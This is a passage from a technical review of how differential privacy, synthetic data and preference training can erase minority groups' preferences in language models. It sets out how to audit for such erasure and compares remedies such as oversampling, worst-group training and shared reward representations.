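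If exactly one candidate mentions an imam, it gets 50 votes and is almost certain to survive. If ten candidates mention one in different words and the votes divide evenly, each gets five votes and has only a 7% chance of surviving. About half the time, none of the ten survives, although 50 people hold the view. If no candidate mentions an imam, the 50 votes go to the nearest alternative, perhaps an answer about consulting older relatives, and make that answer look more popular than it is. Weaker privacy would help when votes are divided, but not when the candidate is missing. Grouping similar answers before counting would also help with divided votes, provided that it didn't group answers about imams with answers about relatives.

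Gao and Yang's method, which adds private judgments to public prompts and model-written answers, has the same limit. The judgments can't help a value that appears in none of the answers, and when an answer does express the value, the scoring models may still rank that answer below the majority's.

Noise can also hide a loss from anyone who only counts categories. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly retrained small image generators on a mixture of fresh real images and the previous generator's output, and tested the effect of adding random noise, without a privacy guarantee, to that output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, the rarer category, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise pushed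 images of other items into the bag category and made the real bags less typical. Similarly, the number of answers labelled "religious" could stay steady while the specific answers that believers prefer disappeared.

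## Measuring erasure: an audit step by step

To find out whether a group's preferences survived, an auditor has to compare the finished model with the group's original choices. The audit has five steps.

1. Set aside some of the original human preferences before anyone adds noise or generates new data.
2. Define groups both by demographics and by shared answers.
3. Train four versions of the model, on human or synthetic data, with and without privacy protection.
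4. Repeat each version several times.
5. Report every group's result separately, with its uncertainty.

Gopinadh and colleagues call for audits before deployment and for tests on preference data from real products, but no published study appears to have carried out all five steps. Parts of the procedure come from existing studies. The numerical examples are calculated unless they come from a named study.

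### The held-out answers

The auditor should split the data by person and by prompt. Otherwise a model may do well on someone's test answers because it trained on her other answers, without having learned what the rest of her group prefers. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned public opinion survey questions into chatbot prompts and set aside 265 of 1,330 questions before preparing data for any group.

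Held-out comparisons can reveal the loss of a preference only if they gave people a chance to express it. When an ordinary model writes both answers, few pairs include a traditional one, so the results of a test built from such pairs would barely change if traditional answers disappeared. The auditor should add pairs with deliberately dissimilar answers, including some written by members of small groups.

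It also helps to ask some people the same question twice, because their consistency limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose people repeat their choice 68% of the time, as the ten judges in the memory study did. If every comparison is equally hard and offers two options, each person picks her usual answer 80% of the time, so even a perfect model could match only 80% of her answers.

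### Two ways to define a group

Demographic groups are easy to explain, and discrimination law protects many of them, but their members often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within groups of raters using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and also among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 among Black, white, liberal and conservative raters. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check a reference population, not to assume that a group has one standard view.

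Grouping people by their answers can find minorities that no demographic category would pick out, such as people who want no jokes about death. But it can miss a demographic group whose members are all badly served but disagree with one another. For example, some Muslims may want an imam involved in a medical decision, while others may want only the patient to decide. Grouping by answers would put them in different clusters, and neither cluster's result would show that the model had become worse at questions about Islam in general.

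Defining a group by its members' answers can also bias the audit. In the pooled example, 95% of raters choose A 20% of the time and the other 5% choose it 70% of the time. Suppose the auditor forms a group from everyone who chose A in at least four of five comparisons. The group chose A 85% of the time in those comparisons but will choose it only about 60% of the time in new ones, because some members qualified by chance. If the auditor compared the model with the first five answers, a model that matched the group's true rate would appear to have a 25-point loss. The auditor must therefore use separate answers to define the group and to test the model.

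### Four versions of the model

Training on both kinds of data, with and without privacy protection, separates the effect of synthetic data from the effect of noise. The invented results below show how often each version agrees with one group's held-out choices.

| Training data | No privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 61% |
| Synthetic | 58% | 49% |

If the group's own inconsistency limits agreement to 80%, the drop from 80% to 66% comes from ordinary training and disagreement within the group. Adding privacy protection to human data lowers agreement by another 5 points, while using synthetic data without privacy protection lowers it by 8. Doing both lowers it by 17 points, 4 more than the two separate losses combined. A developer who tested only the last version would see the group's poor result but not know which part of the process to change.

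The versions should use the same reference model, β and number of records. Synthetic data are easy to generate in bulk, so a developer who plans to use a hundred times as many records should also test a version of that size. The learning rate and batch size should be tuned separately for each version, because settings chosen for non-private training can make privacy look more harmful than it is.

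The extra 4-point loss is harder to measure than the others. It is a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the chance errors of all four versions. Detecting it takes about twice as many comparisons per version as detecting a difference of the same size between two versions.

### Repeated runs

Two training runs on the same data can give different results for a small group. Suppose a group's agreement varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run of each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so even a 10-point gap could be due to chance. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.5 points. Testing the same two models on more comparisons would not reduce this source of error.

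Each repeat needs new noise for a private version and newly generated data for a synthetic one. If the auditor reuses one set of flipped labels, an unlucky draw will harm the same group every time and look like systematic bias. When the noise is new each time, a loss that recurs in the same group is evidence of systematic bias, as it was in the two runs of the census algorithm.

Ali and colleagues repeated their experiments on seven models, and Zhao and colleagues on four. This shows whether a result holds beyond one model, but not how much chance affects the result for each model.

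Zhao and colleagues also used bootstrapping to estimate how much their results depended on the choice of test questions. They drew 1,000 new sets of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gaps between groups for each set. When each person supplies many answers, the auditor should also resample people, keeping each person's answers together, because those answers tend to be alike.

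### Four measures of erasure

The simplest measure is accuracy on a group's own choices, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model ranks the group's chosen answer higher. It uses real decisions, but it changes only when a ranking flips. A preference can therefore lose most of its strength while accuracy barely changes, as happened with the margins under randomized response. The model may also rank the chosen answer above the rejected one but give it such a low probability that it never writes it.

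*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports the preference margin, which is the difference between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The paper uses it alongside win rates because it does not depend on how the model's answers are sampled or on a model judge. The margin can also show a preference weakening before the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. But longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so a group that likes long answers may have a low margin regardless of the effect of training. Subtracting the reference model's margin on the same pairs removes most of this problem.

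Total variation measures the distance between the answers a group gives and the answers the model gives. If the group chooses answer k with probability p_k and the model gives it with probability q_k, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model and the group have no answers in common. This invented example has four possible answers, one of which nobody in the group chose.

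| Answer | Group | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| B | 15% | 4% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Chance that two answers differ | 34% | 10% | 72% |
| Total variation from the group | | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Model 1 exaggerates the leading view. Model 2's answers are far more varied but further from the group's, and a fifth of them express a view that nobody holds. Noise from randomized response can produce this kind of spread. Someone who measured only variety might wrongly conclude that Model 2 had restored the minority's answers.

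Total variation gives little weight to rare answers. A model that gave A 85% of the time and B 15% of the time would have a distance of only 0.05, although it had erased C. Sampling error also makes a model look less accurate for small groups than it is. If a group splits evenly between two answers and the model matches it exactly, the average distance will still be about 0.07 with a sample of 30 respondents and about 0.01 with a sample of 1,000.

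A third measure counts reversed majorities. The auditor starts with the questions where a group has a clear majority view and the baseline model agrees with it, and calculates the share where the altered model prefers another answer. This shows changes that members of the group would notice, but it doesn't cover minorities within the group. It also depends on identifying the majority correctly. If 60% of a group prefers A, a sample of 30 people will show a tie or a majority for B about 18% of the time, compared with 3% for a sample of 100.

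Zhao and colleagues used a related measure, the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer was the group's most common one. They counted a question only if more than 30 members of the group had answered it. To check whether a model trained for one group had learned that group's views or just widely popular ones, they looked at questions on which groups disagreed. Before training, the models matched a group's most common answer on 29% of these questions. After DPO, they matched their own group's answer on 41% and another group's on 28%. So the training had taught them something specific to their group, although they still missed its most common answer more than half the time.

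The fourth measure is the share of values in the original human data that the model still expresses. The auditor lists these values, writes prompts where each one matters, and samples many answers from the model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used a comparable reference, a 75-clause constitution that other researchers had obtained from a representative US panel, separately from the training data.

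This measure is the best of the four at detecting the complete loss of a value, but it requires many samples. If the model expresses a value in 1% of its answers, the value has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers and a 95% chance in 300. A value that appears once in 300 answers counts as preserved by this measure, but few people who hold it will ever see it. People who hold the value should also judge whether an answer expresses it, because a model judge may accept a caricature.

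### When the average improves and a group loses

Suppose 90% of test comparisons come from a majority and 10% from a minority. A new version of the model raises agreement with the majority from 70% to 74% and lowers agreement with the minority from 65% to 50%. Overall agreement rises from 69.5% to 71.6%, but if both groups count equally, the average falls from 67.5% to 62%.

Imai and colleagues found that this kind of weighting matters in real preference data. They trained a small Llama model with DPO on two datasets with varied annotators and compared its preference margins across education levels. Groups with few annotators tended to have lower margins than either average. The study used only 425 test comparisons per dataset, so the figures for the smallest groups are uncertain. Equal weighting can also hide a loss for one small group when a gain for another cancels it out.

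Inequality between groups can grow even when every group gains. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models for 13 demographic groups in five categories, using the same number of examples for each group within a category. Every group's result improved after DPO, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five categories. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, so their gap roughly doubled. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. The bootstrap analysis supported the wider gaps for politics, gender and marital status, but the wider gaps for education and income could be due to chance.

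A report should also show which group gains and which loses. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) includes this in its definition of unfairness by keeping the plus or minus sign on each difference, while earlier auditing studies used only the size.

### How many comparisons a group needs

Suppose one version of a model agrees with a group's choices 70% of the time and another agrees 60% of the time. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of comparisons needed for each version is approximately

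$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is about 350.

Randomized response in the held-out labels makes the fall harder to detect. At ε = 1, a model that agrees with 70% of the true labels agrees with 59% of the noisy ones, and one that agrees with 60% of the true labels agrees with 55% of the noisy ones. The 10-point fall shrinks to less than 5 points, and the number of comparisons needed to detect it rises to about 1,800.

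| Agreement falls from 70% to | No label noise | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 100 | 450 |
| 60% | 350 | 380 | 1,800 |
| 65% | 1,370 | 1,490 | 7,200 |

These figures assume that each version is tested on a separate random set of comparisons. Testing both versions on the same set takes fewer comparisons, because the auditor can ignore cases where both are right or both are wrong. McNemar's test, which Zhao and colleagues used, does this. If the two versions disagree on 20% of comparisons, the auditor needs about 155 comparisons without label noise and about 730 at ε = 1.

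Other features of real data increase the number of comparisons required. If each person makes ten comparisons and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the requirement rises by 90%. At the same correlation, the four annotators who made 50 comparisons each would supply the equivalent of only 34 independent ones. Testing many groups also raises the requirement. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter level of 0.25% per group lowers that chance to about 5% but nearly doubles the number of comparisons each group needs.

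If a group makes up 5% of raters, a random held-out set needs 7,000 comparisons to include 350 from that group, or 36,000 to include 1,800. For a group that makes up 1%, the figures are 35,000 and 180,000. Recruiting extra people from small groups for the test is far cheaper, but only works if the auditor can find them.

### Measuring groups without exposing them

Auditing for erasure requires knowing who belongs to a group, which may be the information that privacy protection is meant to hide. Grouping people by shared answers does not avoid this problem, because someone who keeps choosing answers that involve an imam has probably revealed her religion.

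The people who need the audit most may also face the greatest privacy risk. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov and Novruzova (2026) tested how easily an attacker could tell whether a record from a particular group was in a model's training data. Results for the whole population hid differences between groups, and differential privacy protected some groups more than others and reduced performance unevenly. They studied machine learning in general, not preference training, but their findings are a reason to audit privacy group by group as well.

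An auditor can keep the held-out labels exact in a secure system and add noise only to the published results. Suppose 350 people each supply one comparison, and a trusted party adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the count of comparisons where the model agreed with the person's label. The noise changes the count by one comparison on average, or 0.3 percentage points, while the ordinary margin of error is about 5 points. If 35 people supply ten comparisons each, protecting everything a person contributed raises the average error from noise to about 3 points. In either case, adding noise to every label would cause much more error.

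Measuring fairness reliably under very strong privacy still requires large groups. Zaccour and colleagues found private fairness measures reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, but at an ε of about 0.05 only with more than 5,000 (cited in He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*).

With secure multi-party computation, nobody needs to see the combined records. In the version that He and colleagues describe, a number x represents a person's group and r is a random number. One organisation receives x + r and the other x − r. If x is 1 and r is 37, they receive 38 and −36. Neither number alone identifies the group, but their average is 1, and the two organisations can use this relationship to calculate group results without reconstructing anyone's x in readable form. Whoever generates r must delete it, because anyone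 who has r and either organisation's number can work out x. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses multi-party computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race without seeing individual employers' private data.

This protects the inputs but not the result. If a group has one member, its exact average is that person's answer. So a published audit still needs a minimum group size or added noise, and either can hide the smallest minorities.

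LinkedIn combines several of these methods to test its ranking systems for racial bias. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, so the company estimates it for the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. One team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic categories, using surname, location and census tables. It combines these estimates with the voluntary reports, after applying randomized response to the reports.
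2. Another team holds the ranking system's scores and outcomes.
3. Both teams encrypt their data and match members without seeing each other's readable records.
4. The first team calculates totals on the encrypted data, and the second decrypts only those totals.
5. The system deletes all data about individual members.

Someone with a 30% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.3 of a person in that group's average. This avoids assigning anyone a race, but it can dilute or even hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of a group's choices and 70% of everyone else's, and the group makes up 30% of the people being compared. If surname and location don't help predict membership, everyone gets a 30% probability. The estimates for the group and for everyone else are then both 67%, and the 10-point gap disappears.

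A preference audit could use the same structure, with one team holding group membership and another a record of which choices each model version matched. The estimates themselves would be less useful, because surnames and addresses are weak evidence of whether someone wants an imam consulted and no evidence of their taste in jokes. LinkedIn also sets minimum population sizes. Its system shows that private group measurement is practical at large scale, but not that it can find rare values.

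### Whether people will share the data

He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data to check hiring systems for bias. Participants put the type of data and the privacy protection first when they ranked features of such a scheme directly, but the purpose of the fairness check and the payment mattered more when they chose between complete scenarios. They trusted research centres more than companies, and preferred split storage of their data to anonymisation alone.

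Participants were also more willing to share when a scheme asked for more data or planned to use the data more widely. He and colleagues suggest that people thought their data would then contribute more to fairness. These were hypothetical choices about hiring, so they are weak evidence of what chatbot users would do.

LinkedIn's 6% reflects actual behaviour, though only in one company's voluntary survey. At the same rate, a group that makes up 5% of 100,000 users would yield about 300 identified members. If each supplies one comparison, that is close to the 350 needed, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this difference statistically. The corrected results showed the right direction of bias but did not give a reliable estimate of its size.

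### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and He and colleagues cite arguments that job seekers may not feel free to refuse an employer. Annotators who depend on a vendor for work could be in a similar position.

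Since 27 July 2026, developers have had another legal basis for some audits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act and deleted Article 10(5), which had covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article also allows, but does not require, providers of other AI systems and models to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The use must be "strictly necessary", wording that EU data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January to keep, according to the National Law Review. The bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

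It is unclear whether the loss of a preference would meet the test. A model that stopped giving useful answers to Muslims might meet it, but one that joked about death probably would not. The article emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, which seems to describe models that train on their own synthetic data.

Article 4a sets six conditions, and several of them would shape an audit:

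- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The poor record of simulated respondents would support a developer's case on this point.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with current security and privacy methods, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data. This could rule out sending group labels to an outside auditor. A system like LinkedIn's, which runs inside one company, fits more easily than one that relies on a third party, and the article does not specify how the rule applies to encrypted shares.
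- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The deletion rule makes it harder to test later models on the same people. A developer could keep the held-out preferences without the group labels, but would then have to collect new labels for the next audit. If participants consent, the developer could keep the old labels instead.

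The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a position that would weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The privacy group noyb attacked it in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*. The position is not law, and in mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned.

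## Limiting erasure: the choices and what each costs

When an audit shows that a group's preferences are disappearing, a developer can change how it collects records, protects them, estimates from them, trains on them or adds synthetic ones. Earlier changes help most, because later ones can't recover preferences that the records have already lost. No published study appears to have tested these remedies on preference models trained with differential privacy. The evidence comes from surveys, simulations and models trained without it, and figures without a named source are calculated.

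### Asking more people from small groups

The error in a group's estimate depends on how many of its members answer and hardly at all on the group's size. Recruiting in proportion to population therefore worked badly for small groups in the income surveys that Ko and colleagues simulated. In Nebraska, a proportional 1% sample met its error target for the state as a whole, but the estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents had larger errors and often missed the target. In Connecticut, spreading the same budget almost equally across groups met every group's target and raised the error for white residents only slightly.

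Developers can make the same trade with preference data. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 comparisons and a group makes up 1% of the population. Proportional recruitment yields 100 comparisons from the group, which gives a 70% preference a margin of error of 9 points. With 500 comparisons, the margin falls to 4 points. Collecting 400 fewer comparisons from everyone else raises their margin by about 0.02 points.

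Buying the 400 comparisons on top of the original budget adds a modest cost, though finding the annotators is often harder than paying them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and told them to follow their own opinions instead of a rubric. At those rates, 400 comparisons would cost between about $900 and $3,000 if each took five minutes.

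Oversampling gives a developer a better picture of a group's preferences but changes the model's output much less. In the pooled example, where the majority chooses A 20% of the time and the minority 70%, raising the minority from 5% to 20% of the records lifts A's overall rate from 22.5% to 30%, so a single reward model for everyone would still rank A below B. The extra comparisons also need deliberately dissimilar answers, or none of the options will reflect the new annotators' values.

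### Agreeing on what to collect

A community may not want a company to hold its preferences at all. Indigenous groups have developed the most explicit rules on this. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and the OCAP principles, under which First Nations in Canada control the collection and use of their information. It gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that turned down companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for using them.

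*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that communities write the annotation guidelines, decide what counts as a correct response, and keep the right to withdraw their data and control later uses. It adds that some communities may not want a system to recognise or record certain speech. Community control over guidelines matters at least as much for preference data as for speech, because the developer's idea of a "good answer" may already exclude the community's. Ziems and colleagues warn that more diverse data may not be enough without continuing community oversight.

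According to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), these agreements take significant time and trust-building, which limits how fast a project can grow. Withdrawal is also hard to honour in full. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) lets contributors revoke their consent, which covers model training and open-source distribution. But deleting a record from the lab's dataset doesn't remove it from copies others have downloaded or from models already trained on it. An agreement should therefore state whether withdrawal covers only future training runs or also requires the developer to retrain existing models.

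Community control can also hide minorities within the community. When leaders refuse on behalf of a congregation, some members may have wanted to take part, or may disagree with the leaders about medical decisions. The model will also still answer the community's questions, as the reference model would, so refusal does not make it neutral.

### Spending privacy where it matters

Protecting only sensitive choices can preserve much more information about them. Suppose someone makes 100 comparisons, two of them about religion and medicine, and the developer uses randomized response to give her user-level privacy at ε = 1. If the developer protects all 100 labels, the two about religion and medicine together carry as much information as about 0.00005 noise-free comparisons. If it protects only those two, they carry as much as 0.12. The developer has to choose which labels to protect by the topic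 of the prompt, since a rule that depended on her answers would reveal them. Her other 98 choices are left unprotected, and some of those may give clues to her religion too.

Correcting for known flips doesn't weaken privacy, because the flip rate can be public. The correction removes the drift towards the reference model but can't restore the information lost to flipping.

Corrected estimates can exceed 100%. If 95% of a group prefers A and the developer has 50 comparisons at ε = 1, this happens more than a third of the time. Capping the estimates at 100% lowers their average to about 92%, the opposite of the upward bias in small census counts. Developers should therefore use unadjusted figures for analysis and capped ones only for display. The drawback is having to explain to readers why a table of unadjusted figures contains a preference of 108%.

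The amount of detail should also fit the size of the group, as it did in the Census Bureau's age tables. Splitting 200 comparisons across four topics roughly doubles the margin of error for each topic.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians often improve a poor estimate for a small group by combining it with the average of other groups. The combined estimate is

$$\hat p = w\,p_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{others}}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

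τ is the typical spread of true preferences between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's own estimate. The weight w on the group's own data is high when groups differ a lot or when the group's estimate is precise. The weights below assume a 70% preference and a τ of 10 points.

| Comparisons from the group | No label noise | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
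| 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Suppose other groups prefer A 50% of the time on average. With 50 comparisons and no noise, combining the group's estimate with that average changes it from 70% to 64%. Under randomized response at ε = 1, it becomes 56%. This usual remedy for noise therefore moves a minority's estimate towards the majority's, and moves it further when privacy is stronger. If the other groups' average were 40%, the estimate under randomized response would be 49%, and the group would appear to prefer B.

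Borrowing is still worthwhile for most groups. In the noisy case with 50 comparisons, it cuts the typical error, averaged over all groups, from 15 points to about 8. But it makes estimates worse for the groups with the most distinctive values. If a group's true preference lies more than about 21 points from the others' average, its own noisy data gives a better estimate than borrowing does. Few groups are that unusual when τ is 10 points.

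A developer can reduce the damage by combining a group's estimate with data from similar groups instead of the whole population. For a question about consulting an imam, these could be other communities that involve clergy in medical decisions. Whoever chooses the comparison groups influences the answer, so the developer should report the group's own estimate next to the combined one. The developer must also estimate τ by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance between the groups' results. This calculation requires the unadjusted figures, because capping makes groups look more alike than they are.

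### Training for the worst-served group

Better estimates won't help a group if training then averages its preferences away. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore replace the usual training objective with one that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

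Each group u has its own reward model r_u. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works in four steps.

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 3.

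The developer doesn't need demographic labels, because the first two steps group raters by their answers. In a test with simulated raters from two groups, every rater was in the right cluster after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models with the original one on three pairs of opposed preferences, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows their average win rates over the three pairs.

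| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

MaxMin-RLHF served the second group much better than ordinary training on lopsided data did, without visibly hurting the first. But the paper describes learning the separate reward models from evenly divided raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row the advantage is only about four points, which could be due to chance with 50 test prompts.

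The result of worst-group training also depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's reward scale, because comparisons fix only the difference between two answers' scores. In the pooled example, the majority scores A 1.39 points below B and the minority scores it 0.85 points above. Ignoring the penalty, the model never gives A if the developer sets B's score to zero for both groups, and always gives A if the developer sets A's score to zero. If the developer instead measures how far each group falls short of its own favourite answer, the model gives A 38% of the time. This last convention is the easiest to defend, but the formula doesn't require it.

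One objection to worst-group training is that it can give a tiny group enormous weight. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains the logic in its favor. Suppose a change to the model takes an amount Δ from each person in the worst-off group, a share h of the population, and gives Δ to each of the others. The average rises by (1 − 2h)Δ, so ordinary training accepts the change whenever the group is smaller than half. Worst-group training rejects it however small h is. That protects a 1% minority, but it would also deny 999,999 people an improvement to spare one person an equal loss.

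Noise makes the problem worse, because a group can look worst off by chance. Suppose a model satisfies each of 20 groups 70% of the time, and the developer estimates each group's rate from 50 comparisons. Without label noise, the lowest estimate will be about 12 points too low on average. At ε = 1 it will be about 28 points too low, and training will favour a group that is no worse off than the others. Capping each group's weight and requiring a minimum number of people before a group counts separately would limit both problems, but would leave the smallest groups to ordinary averaging.

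Another objection is that some minority values are harmful. If the worst-served raters want insulting answers, the method gives priority to that preference. The same problem arises when developers build data from surveys. Agarwal and colleagues kept every value as respondents had stated it, so a respondent's belief that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to jobs than women, led to training examples defending that view. The trained models still changed little on gender equality, possibly because of the original model's safety training. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether reproducing such views would be faithful representation or harmful bias, and leave the decision to others.

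A developer has to decide which answers are unacceptable. The safest procedure is to write the rules before looking at who prefers each answer, apply them to majority preferences as well, and record what they remove. An audit can then distinguish preferences removed on purpose from those lost by accident. But a company that writes the rules alone can label a value harmful simply because it is unfamiliar.

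### Sharing what groups have in common

Separate reward models waste data, because groups that disagree about faith may still agree that an answer should be accurate and clear. *SharedRep-RLHF* keeps the worst-group objective but gives the reward models a common part:

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\, w_u$$

The numbers φ(x, y) describe the prompt and answer. The matrix B, which is learned from everyone's records, converts them into a few shared traits. Only the short list of weights w_u is specific to group u, and it represents how much the group cares about each trait.

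The paper tests this on simulated groups. For film reviews, the majority wants short text, while the minority wants text that is mainly positive but also short. For mathematics, the majority mostly wants brevity and the minority mostly wants step-by-step explanation, though both give some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, shared |
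|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Worst-group training with the true rewards, which no real developer has, scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on maths. For a 1% minority, sharing closed a little over 40% of the gap to those scores on both tasks. Sharing also raised the majority's score on film reviews from 0.445 to 0.693.

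Sharing did worse than MaxMin-RLHF on maths once the minority reached 15%. The borrowing formula would predict this, since a group with enough records of its own gains little from people who want the opposite. But the results are too erratic to confirm that explanation. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which more data can't explain, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

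The paper also proves an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even if the group's own share of the data does not. Taken literally, the bound implies accurate weights even for a group that supplied no records, so it is too optimistic for very small groups. A model can learn what religious advice looks like from shared data, but it needs data from the group's members to learn how much they want it.

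Worst-group training does not always favour the smaller group. In a third test, on chatbot conversations, the majority had the lower reward, so the objective favoured the majority. Sharing still raised the score of a 1% minority from −0.038 to 0.017, compared with an ideal of 0.032.

### Giving different groups different answers

All these methods produce one model that treats everyone alike, so it can't fully satisfy groups with opposite preferences. A model given information about the user can avoid this. Training a separate model for each group is impractical because people belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and most would have almost no data.

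Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this fragmentation. Their algorithm keeps one set of answer probabilities for each group, combines the sets for the groups a user belongs to, and then updates those sets from that user's single comparison. They measure distortion, which is the satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed mix of answers divided by the satisfaction it actually gets, so 1 means no loss. On human ratings of four coffees, with simulated comparisons, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignores groups.

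Brodkey and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds for every group at once. The total number of comparisons required grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share, so a 1% group requires 20 times as many as a 20% group. The guarantee is also very conservative. With four answers, ten groups and 95% confidence, the formula requires more than 200,000 comparisons from a group to ensure that no alternative beats the model by more than 10 percentage points among that group's members. With 200 comparisons, it guarantees nothing. The coffee results show that the method can work with far less data, but without that assurance.

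This approach requires knowing each user's groups whenever she asks a question, which intrudes on privacy more than holding labels for training. It also encourages stereotyping. If 70% of a group prefers A, a model that gives A to every member gives 30% of them the wrong answer because of a label. Agarwal and colleagues describe this dilemma for countries, where a model that defaults to the national average risks stereotyping and one that ignores it erases real differences. When the stakes are personal, asking is better than inferring. A model can ask who the patient would want involved, and the person's reply is better evidence than her surname or nationality. This adds a question, and some people will find even that intrusive.

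### Anchoring and checking generated data

Developers can supplement a small set of human comparisons with generated ones if they use the human records to decide which preferences the generated ones express. They can set the proportions in advance, for example by requiring that 70% of the comparisons generated for a group favour A, and keep the original records in the training set. In the PLURAL results for India, real survey answers improved a model more than invented personas did.

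The check has to cover each group separately. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that synthetic data can match a population's overall averages without preserving its subgroups. If a group supplies 5% of the records and its preference for A falls from 70% to 40% in the synthetic data, A's overall share falls by only 1.5 points.

A check on synthetic minority data can be impossible to fail if it reuses the examples that produced the data. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) examines generators that create a new minority example by blending two real ones. The usual test is whether the nearest real example belongs to the minority. It almost always does, because the two originals are still in the comparison set. The paper's remedy is to hold out some real minority records before generation and test against those. The equivalent mistake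 with preferences would be to test whether generated answers resemble the examples in the generator's instructions.

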